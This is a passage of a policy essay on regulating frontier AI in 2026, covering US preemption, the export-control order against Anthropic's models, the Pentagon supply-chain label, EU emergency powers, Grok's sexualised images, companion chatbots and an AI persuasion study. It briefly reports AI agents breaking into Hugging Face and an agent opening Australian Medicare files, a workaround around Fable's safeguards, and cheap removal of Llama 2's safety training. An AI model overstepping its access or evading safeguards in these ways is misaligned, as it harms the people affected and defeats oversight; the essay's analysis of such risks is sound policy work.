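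The case for state rules is stronger for consumer harms. Illinois bans AI therapy, but a rural state with hardly any therapists might reasonably allow it, and each could learn from the other's results. A company can change its product for one state at a modest cost. Victims can also complain to a state attorney general who needs their votes.

This reasoning supports exclusive federal control over some rules but not others. Only the federal government should decide whether a frontier model may be released, because that decision affects everyone. Overlapping state requirements to publish or report information do less harm, because a developer can send much the same document to several offices. This reasoning also does not justify cancelling state laws before a federal law exists.

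### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and from January will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a federal floor would need at least four Republican senators and Trump's signature. To override a veto, Democrats would need eleven Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. A ceiling would need many Democratic votes.

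Either party can therefore block the other, and if nothing passes, the state laws remain. That outcome suits opponents of preemption better than its supporters, so developers who want a single rule may have to accept stricter duties to get it. While they wait, they may also face more state laws. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more states, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. But opinion does not divide strictly by party. In a survey that Hendrix cites, 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

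### International bodies

An international body could help with standards and testing. Technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have already published more than 20 standards on AI. Governments could also use an international body to agree on common methods for measuring AI models' hacking ability and to warn one another about incidents. With such a warning, Australia might have learned sooner that an OpenAI agent had opened its Medicare files.

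Google suggests that other countries could accept FARO's approval of a model without repeating the tests. This would save money for governments with few experts. Gondwe warns that they would also be accepting American priorities, and that an American security regulator might pay little attention to how a model fails in local languages.

Enforcement would be much harder to share. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites because governments signed treaties that let its inspectors in. No comparable treaty covers frontier AI. Without one, an international body could not enter a developer's offices or fine the developer, and it would need a national government to act on its findings. Model weights are also harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal, because a thief can copy the weights without leaving anything missing.

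## What should limit the government's own power over AI developers?

An institution can misuse its power to stop dangerous models by stopping a harmless one or punishing a developer that has annoyed the president, so public law has to limit officials as well as companies. When a health inspector closes a restaurant, the owner can normally ask which statute allows it, get a warning and written reasons, see the evidence, learn when the order ends and challenge it in court. In 2026 the US government acted twice against Anthropic, each time without several of these protections.

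### The order that switched off Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards against hacking. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to export either model or release it to any foreign national, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

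Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets officials privately tell a company it needs a licence for an item that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials had often used these notices, called "is-informed" letters, to stop particular chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

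It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible, partly because an answer might itself be controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

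The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow workaround, and that rival models could find the same minor flaws. AISI's tests of an earlier Mythos model make the general worry credible, but they can't show whether Fable's safeguards failed.

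In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress from both parties requested Commerce's technical evaluations and asked whether it had held rival models to the same standard and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House hearing that the government had made its own assessment. He said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

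The letter applied "until further notice", as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) shows. On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that, in his final letter, he said Anthropic had pledged to deter security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. An earlier letter mentioned a similar commitment without elaborating, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The episode may therefore have left Anthropic with lasting obligations that the public can't read.

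Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026), but the controls ended a week later. Such cases are hard to win. Courts can normally overturn a US agency's decision if it is arbitrary, but a federal statute exempts most export-control decisions from that kind of review (FindLaw). A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

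### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September it insisted on a model available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government could have stopped buying Claude, but instead President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in late February and early March 2026. They also told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin sets out these facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order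 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. In San Francisco, Lin first suspended the measures and then, in August, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them and had no real basis for fearing that it would sabotage its model. Her ruling is still in effect.

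On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeal court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work. In the majority's view, the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. The department's concern is reasonable for an army, since a commander whose software refuses an instruction has the same problem whether the supplier acted from malice or conscience. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think the statute covered a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

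The majority's treatment of procedure is harder to defend. The statute gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond, except in urgent cases. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority considered any procedural failings harmless because a hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. If so, an official can skip the hearing whenever he has already made up his mind. The claim of urgency also looks weak, because the two sides had been arguing for months and the military went on using Claude after the designation, as Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* reported.

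On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, while other federal agencies remain free to use it.

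| Limit | June order | Pentagon designation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Plausible but novel | One court found it, another did not |
| Notice | Disputed, with no formal hearing | Months of negotiation, but no formal chance to respond |
| Reasons | A general risk, without details | Fear that Anthropic would alter Claude |
| Evidence | Only verbal, according to Anthropic | "Slim" in one court, "ample" in the other |
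| Time limit | None | None, and the order to agencies was permanent |
| Court review | A customer's lawsuit, which the end of the controls overtook | Two rulings, with a rehearing request pending |

### Two emergency powers in Europe

The EU has written its powers into statutes. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Article 36 of the Digital Services Act lets it require very large platforms and search engines to respond to a crisis.

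| | AI Act, Article 93 | DSA, Article 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission | The Commission, if a board of national regulators recommends it |
| Grounds | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or health in the EU or a significant part of it |
| What the company must do | Comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model | Assess its part in the threat, choose measures against it, and report |
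| Time limit | None | Three months, which the Commission can extend by up to three more |
| Publication | Article 93 does not require it | The Commission must publish the decision |
| Appeal | EU courts | EU courts |

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article sets no such condition for ordering a model's withdrawal, a more drastic step, although the general principle of proportionality still applies. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. It can also accept a developer's commitments and make them binding by formal decision, whereas Anthropic's commitments to Lutnick rest on private letters.

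Article 36 has stricter limits than the power to order a recall, even though a crisis measure for a platform is usually milder. The platform chooses its own measures, so the Commission can't use the article to order the removal of a particular post. But "crisis" is a broad term, so the complaint that vague duties lead platforms to remove lawful posts applies here too.

A company can challenge either kind of decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, challenged its DSA designation in June 2023 and lost in September 2025. If a frontier developer's model would be out of date after a wait that long, the developer would depend almost entirely on a quick suspension.

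### Pressure without an order

Officials may not need to use a formal power if a company knows they have it. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A June executive order had set up a voluntary system for showing models to the government before release. When a congressman asked how the government would persuade the next developer to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had tools to limit the spread of their models, which a developer could reasonably take as a threat.

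The US Supreme Court considered similar pressure in a dispute over speech, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had told an insurer that she would overlook its other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment by coercing a company to punish someone else's speech. But an appeals court later ruled that the NRA could not collect damages from her. Her former department now contains the office that administers New York's frontier AI law.

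In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had urged platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the officials had acted unlawfully, because the plaintiffs had not shown that government pressure was likely to harm them in the future. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating and had started doing so before much of the pressure.

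This problem of proof would be worse for a chatbot. Suppose an official reviewing a new model hints that it should say less about corruption allegations against a minister, and the developer complies. Someone whose post disappears from a social network knows what she wrote, but a chatbot's user can't know what the chatbot would otherwise have said. The developer could prove the pressure, but it has a reason to stay silent because it wants approval for its next model. A partial remedy would be to require officials to record any request about a model's answers and publish it after a short delay.

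The government can also influence models' answers through what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. Any buyer may specify what it wants, and a tax office has good reason to refuse a chatbot that lectures people. But training a separate model for the government costs money, so a developer may change the version that everyone uses. A state could not easily order that change directly, given the free-speech rulings described earlier. In 2013 the Supreme Court also held that the government could not require groups to adopt its view of prostitution to receive AIDS funding. A developer could rely on that case if the government tried to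 use a federal contract to control its public product.

### The case for speed and secrecy

Supporters of broad emergency powers can argue that the harm may occur before any hearing can be held. A model can break into AISI's hardest test network in less than a day, while a wait of ten working days lasts two weeks. Publishing the government's reasons could also help attackers, and disclosing evidence from a spy inside a foreign laboratory could get the spy killed.

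Judges often defer to the executive on national security because they lack its intelligence sources and voters can't remove them if they misjudge an attack. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), for example, the Supreme Court refused to let a review board second-guess the denial of a security clearance.

These are good reasons to let officials act before a hearing, but much weaker reasons to let an order continue without one. Deference also depends on officials being honest with the court. In *Korematsu* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime treatment of Japanese Americans after government lawyers held back an intelligence report that undermined their claims of military necessity. The Justice Department admitted this in 2011. Judges can read classified evidence in private, so secrecy does not rule out review.

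### An order that expires

American surveillance law offers a model. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the court doesn't approve, the surveillance has to stop. A similar procedure for frontier models could work like this:

1. A named official restricts a model at once, after finding in writing that it poses an immediate danger from a fixed list, such as help with weapons or attacks on computer networks, and that no milder step would be enough.
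2. Within 24 hours, the developer's security-cleared staff receive the reasons and enough evidence to reproduce the problem.
3. Within three days, government testers check whether rival models can do the same thing.
4. The order lapses after seven days unless a judge extends it, in a closed hearing if necessary, for up to 30 days. Any longer restriction needs a full hearing.
5. The government publishes a summary when the order ends, with any commitments the developer has made.

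Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to seek a hearing. Under this proposal, the restriction would end unless the government went to court. The law would also have to forbid a second order on the same facts, or officials could issue a new one every week.

Under these rules, the June order would have lapsed on 19 June unless the government had persuaded a judge to extend it. Commerce would have had to explain why Fable was too dangerous when, according to Anthropic, rival models could do the same things. It might have succeeded, and customers might then have waited just as long. Judges might also approve almost everything, as critics say the surveillance court does. Usually only the government's lawyers appear in that court, so letting the developer's security-cleared lawyers argue against the order should help. The judge would still need independent technical advice.

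The Pentagon dispute calls for a different rule, because no emergency order stopped the public from using Claude. The Pentagon should be able to stop buying a product that doesn't suit it without proving that the supplier is dangerous. But it should have to give the supplier the normal 30 days to respond before it bars other companies from using that product in defence work, unless it can show a court why it could not wait.

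## Where do the mixed cases belong?

X, Elon Musk's social network, has the chatbot Grok built in, so a user can generate an illegal picture and publish it without leaving the site. Six cases, some real and some hypothetical, help show where platform law should stop and frontier law should begin. In several of them, much of the regulation comes from a third kind of law, such as criminal law or a statute written for chatbots.

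| Case | Law that should lead | Supporting law | Main enforcer | Problem with the other regime alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sexualised AI image on a social network | Platform law | A ban on tools that make such images | Platform regulator, with police for the tools | Frontier law offers the victim no takedown and misses small image models |
| A companion chatbot that encourages a child's self-harm | A chatbot safety law, run alongside platform law | Ordinary injury law | Platform regulator or attorney general, and families in court | Frontier law looks for mass casualties |
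| A chatbot that misstates voting rules | Platform law in the EU, election law in the US | Official voting information | The Commission, or state election officials | A frontier regulator would be judging political answers |
| An unreleased model that gives serious help with a biological weapon | Frontier law | Criminal law and checks on DNA orders | Frontier regulator | Platform law needs a service with users |
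| An agent that breaks into a company during a test | Frontier law | Hacking, data-protection and negligence law | Frontier regulator, with police and courts | Platform law doesn't cover the test |
| An open-weight model that someone alters after release | Frontier law until release, criminal law afterwards | Platform law for sites that offer the altered copy | Frontier regulator, then police | Platform law can remove a listing but not private copies |

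### Grok's images on X

Just before Christmas 2025, X users got a button for editing any picture on the network with Grok, and some used it to undress people in photographs, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Vergnolle cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

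Ofcom and the European Commission both opened investigations into X in January 2026, and neither has reached a decision. On 14 October Ofcom said it would now decide from its evidence whether X had met its duties on illegal content. If it suspects a breach, it must send X a provisional view and consider the reply before making a final decision. On 3 December Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided. The Commission had fined X €120 million a year earlier, but for other breaches. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings under the DSA so far, but fines against only three companies, X and the online retailers Temu and AliExpress. The Commission defends this record by saying that its decisions have to survive in court.

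The British investigation has led to some changes without a ruling. Ofcom discovered that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom could not investigate images that people made in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act did not cover it. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, still agreed to block pictures of real people in revealing clothes there, and later to block pornography for British users. Because Ofcom could not have ordered the changes to Grok, SpaceXAI could probably reverse them. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images even when users told it that the people in them had not consented.

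Platform law should lead here because publication did much of the damage, and X already had moderators, a complaints channel and a regulator. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds a duty to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Since 30 September Ofcom has also expected platforms to use hash matching or something equally effective, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) explains. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with the fingerprints of known images. It works well against images that are uploaded repeatedly, but it can't catch one that Grok has just made, because there is no fingerprint on file to match.

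Legislators need rules for the tools that generate abusive images as well as for the images themselves. Britain has made it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. The EU's AI Act has banned "nudifier" systems since 2 December. At the same time, the Commission used the DSA to ask Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users from these tools, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. This division of labour is sensible because the AI Act bans the product, while the DSA puts pressure on the app stores and search engines where people find it.

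Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban before it had enforced its existing rules. Her objection is fair for images on X, because the DSA already required X to assess the risks of its own service and related systems, but it is less convincing for a small undressing app that doesn't host users' posts.

A frontier law would not have helped in either case. Its lists of catastrophic risks do not include these images, and an undressing app can run on a model far too small to meet any compute threshold. A broader duty on developers might have helped. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

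### Companion chatbots and children

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend or partner. In November Ofcom reported that 81 per cent of British children aged 8 to 17 had used some kind of chatbot in the previous six months, and that 9 per cent of those users had used one for company or someone to talk to. That is about 7 per cent of all children that age.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots whatever the size of the model. An operator must have a published procedure for preventing its chatbot from producing material about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report yearly to the state's Office of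 Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has had a similar law, enforced by its attorney general, since November 2025.

A weakness of SB 243 is that a company owes fewer duties to children if it avoids learning its users' ages. A reminder every three hours seems like little protection for a child who is in danger in the first ten minutes. The crisis procedure is more useful because it applies to users of any age.

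Britain is trying to extend platform law to the same chatbots, as the government promised on 16 February. So far ministers have only gained a power to do this by regulation. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), ministers answered amendments from Baroness Kidron by arguing that the power would remove any ambiguity over services like Grok and give them time to consult experts. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports criticism of the power's breadth, since it lets ministers amend any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. That is a lot of power to give ministers to close one loophole, which was still open in late November.

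The duties on illegal content will also fit self-harm badly. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, but the offence requires intent, and a chatbot has none that a court would recognise. The regulations will need to specify whether a message counts as illegal when nobody meant it. Much of the harm may come from legal messages, since a chatbot can make a lonely child more dependent on it over months without breaking the law.

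Ministers have announced other measures aimed at the product itself. DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the technology department's response to a public consultation, promises mandatory breaks for all users under 18 and would ban them from chatbots that mainly offer sexual content. The department wants experts to advise on the length and frequency of the breaks, and plans to have the regulations ready by July 2027. If services have to check ages to apply these rules, Britain will avoid the weakness in California's law, but services will ask many adults to prove their age.

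A separate chatbot law like SB 243 looks better than an extension of the rules on illegal content, because it can regulate the product's design without classifying each message. A platform regulator such as Ofcom could still enforce such a law, since it already deals with age checks and children's safety. Families should keep the right to sue.

### Wrong answers about voting

In July 2024, after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential election, Grok falsely told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had passed in nine states. Five secretaries of state, who oversee elections in their states, wrote to Musk, and X changed Grok to direct election questions to an official website. The officials got this change without a special statute, but they depended on the company's cooperation, and the false answer had circulated for more than a week.

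American law leaves room for a narrow rule on what chatbots tell voters. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court remarked that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a ban would not cover a chatbot's unintentional error. But a state could require chatbots that answer voting questions to link to the official rules, and it could defend that duty as a requirement to provide undisputed facts. Election officials should enforce it because they know the right answers.

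In the EU, platform law can be the main law for a chatbot's mistake about a polling date, because the DSA already requires ChatGPT's search service to assess risks to elections. British law has a gap for such mistakes, and the new power will probably not fill it, because a wrong polling date is normally neither illegal content nor part of a priority offence.

A frontier law alone would serve voters poorly, because the most capable models may well make fewer mistakes about elections than the cheap ones that a local news site uses. Such a law would also draw a safety regulator into political speech.

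### Persuasion as a content harm or a capability

Suppose a chatbot's answers about an election are all accurate, and it still changes more minds than any human campaigner could. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

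In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
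| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate experiment with real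 money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested why the AI won. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

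These results are limited because the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a voter can close the window. Rating a policy differently a few minutes later is also not the same as voting differently in a month. The donations are better evidence of a change in behaviour, although giving to a children's charity is not politically divisive.

There is a good case for treating persuasive power as a capability. The AI led on all ten issues, the experiments used models from four developers, and a laboratory can measure the effect before release. It would be hard to find anything to remove under platform law, because every sentence in a persuasive conversation may be true and lawful.

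But persuasion, unlike help with a biological weapon, is often harmless or good. It raises money for children and could help a doctor talk a patient out of a false belief about vaccines. Whether it does harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose, and whether the person being persuaded knows about it, which a developer cannot determine before release.

A limit on the length and speed of political messages, like the one in the speed test, would not depend on anyone's opinions, but it would annoy people who had asked for a long answer and would not remove the advantage of scale. A million conversations of 14 minutes take about 233,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 130 people. A campaign could use slowed-down AI systems to hold all of them in a day, with each system about as persuasive as a coached champion.

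Dividing the subject is probably best. Frontier law should require developers to measure persuasive power and report the figures, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model. Election, consumer and platform law should govern how that power is used, for example by requiring a campaign's chatbot to disclose that it is an AI and who is paying for it. The EU's Code of Practice already goes further on manipulation, but an American court would probably be more suspicious of a duty to make a model less persuasive.

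### A weapons finding and an escaped agent

If a developer's own test shows that an unreleased model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, there is no post to remove or service to inspect, so platform law has nothing to regulate. The case has to fall mainly under frontier law, and the regulator needs the test result before release. Other laws can make misuse harder, for instance by requiring companies that make DNA to order to check what their customers are buying. Britain is badly placed to handle this case because AISI cannot stop a release. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended an AI bill and a statutory basis for AISI, but the government has not committed to either, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

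A frontier law is also needed to cover agents that break into another company during a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, because the failure occurs at the developer. Hacking, negligence and data-protection law mostly deal with the damage afterwards.

The position is different for an agent on sale to the public. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain in November 2026, the competition regulator got it to change its consumer terms, and the data-protection regulator agreed a voluntary arrangement for monitoring the product. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains that the regulators expect a company to check the legal requirements before launch and again when the agent changes. These checks could work well for an agent that starts to recommend loans, but they would not help if an agent escaped before launch.

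### An open model that someone has altered

In 2023 researchers spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. Someone who alters a model this way may be a student or a criminal, and no frontier law would class either as a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act normally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than removing safeguards takes.

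Frontier law should therefore deal with the decision to publish a model. Before release, the developer should have to test what the model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards, because someone will try once it is public. If the altered model could give serious help with a weapon, the regulator needs to act before the model is released.

For less extreme dangers, the law can target the altered copy. The new British offences on abuse-image generators do this. According to Osborne Clarke, they are aimed partly at models optimised to produce such images. They probably do not cover a general-purpose model whose developer did not make it for that use. Platform law can help by requiring websites and app stores to stop offering the altered version, but it cannot reach the copy on a criminal's own computer.

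### The cost of overlap

Regulating one product under two laws is more expensive than using one, for regulators as well as companies. Within two months of the Grok scandal, Ofcom, the Commission, and the British and Irish data-protection authorities had all opened investigations into the same images. Some of this overlap was justified, because moderating posts and using people's photographs without permission raise different legal questions. But each authority needed its own staff to learn how Grok worked.

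Audits will raise the same problem. OpenAI will have to undergo yearly audits under both the DSA and the Illinois law, and it has also promised outside assessments under the White House accord. OpenAI can easily afford all three, but few specialists can do this work, and a month spent rechecking the same records leaves them less time to test new models.

Some laws already limit the repetition, as the AI Act does with its presumption for risks that a company has managed under the DSA. California's SB 53 lets state officials accept a report made under a federal law if that law's standards are at least as strict. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal for reporting one incident under several cybersecurity and data-protection laws. Legislators could extend the portal to reports about AI models. Regulators would then work from the same facts but could still judge them differently.

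Conflicting orders are more serious, because a company cannot obey both. Platform law may require it to delete an abusive image within two days, while someone investigating the model needs the image and the prompt that produced it. The law can solve this by requiring the company to remove the image from public view and keep a sealed copy for investigators. Testing creates a similar conflict, because a developer that checks whether its model will generate child abuse images risks committing a crime if the model does so. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers run these checks legally.

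Gaps are harder to notice, since nobody complains about an investigation that never starts. DSIT notes that the medicines regulator covers chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. Ofcom covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content. A British companion chatbot could comfort a depressed teenager without doing any of these things, and it would then be outside both regulators' powers.

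Britain's four main digital regulators try to prevent this through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which set out their shared expectations for AI agents in a letter to ministers on 16 November. The forum helps when at least one member has a power it can use, but it cannot create new powers. AISI, which knows most about dangerous models, is not a member. A statute could go further by naming one regulator that must take any AI case until another accepts it in writing, and giving that regulator the power to demand documents in the meantime.
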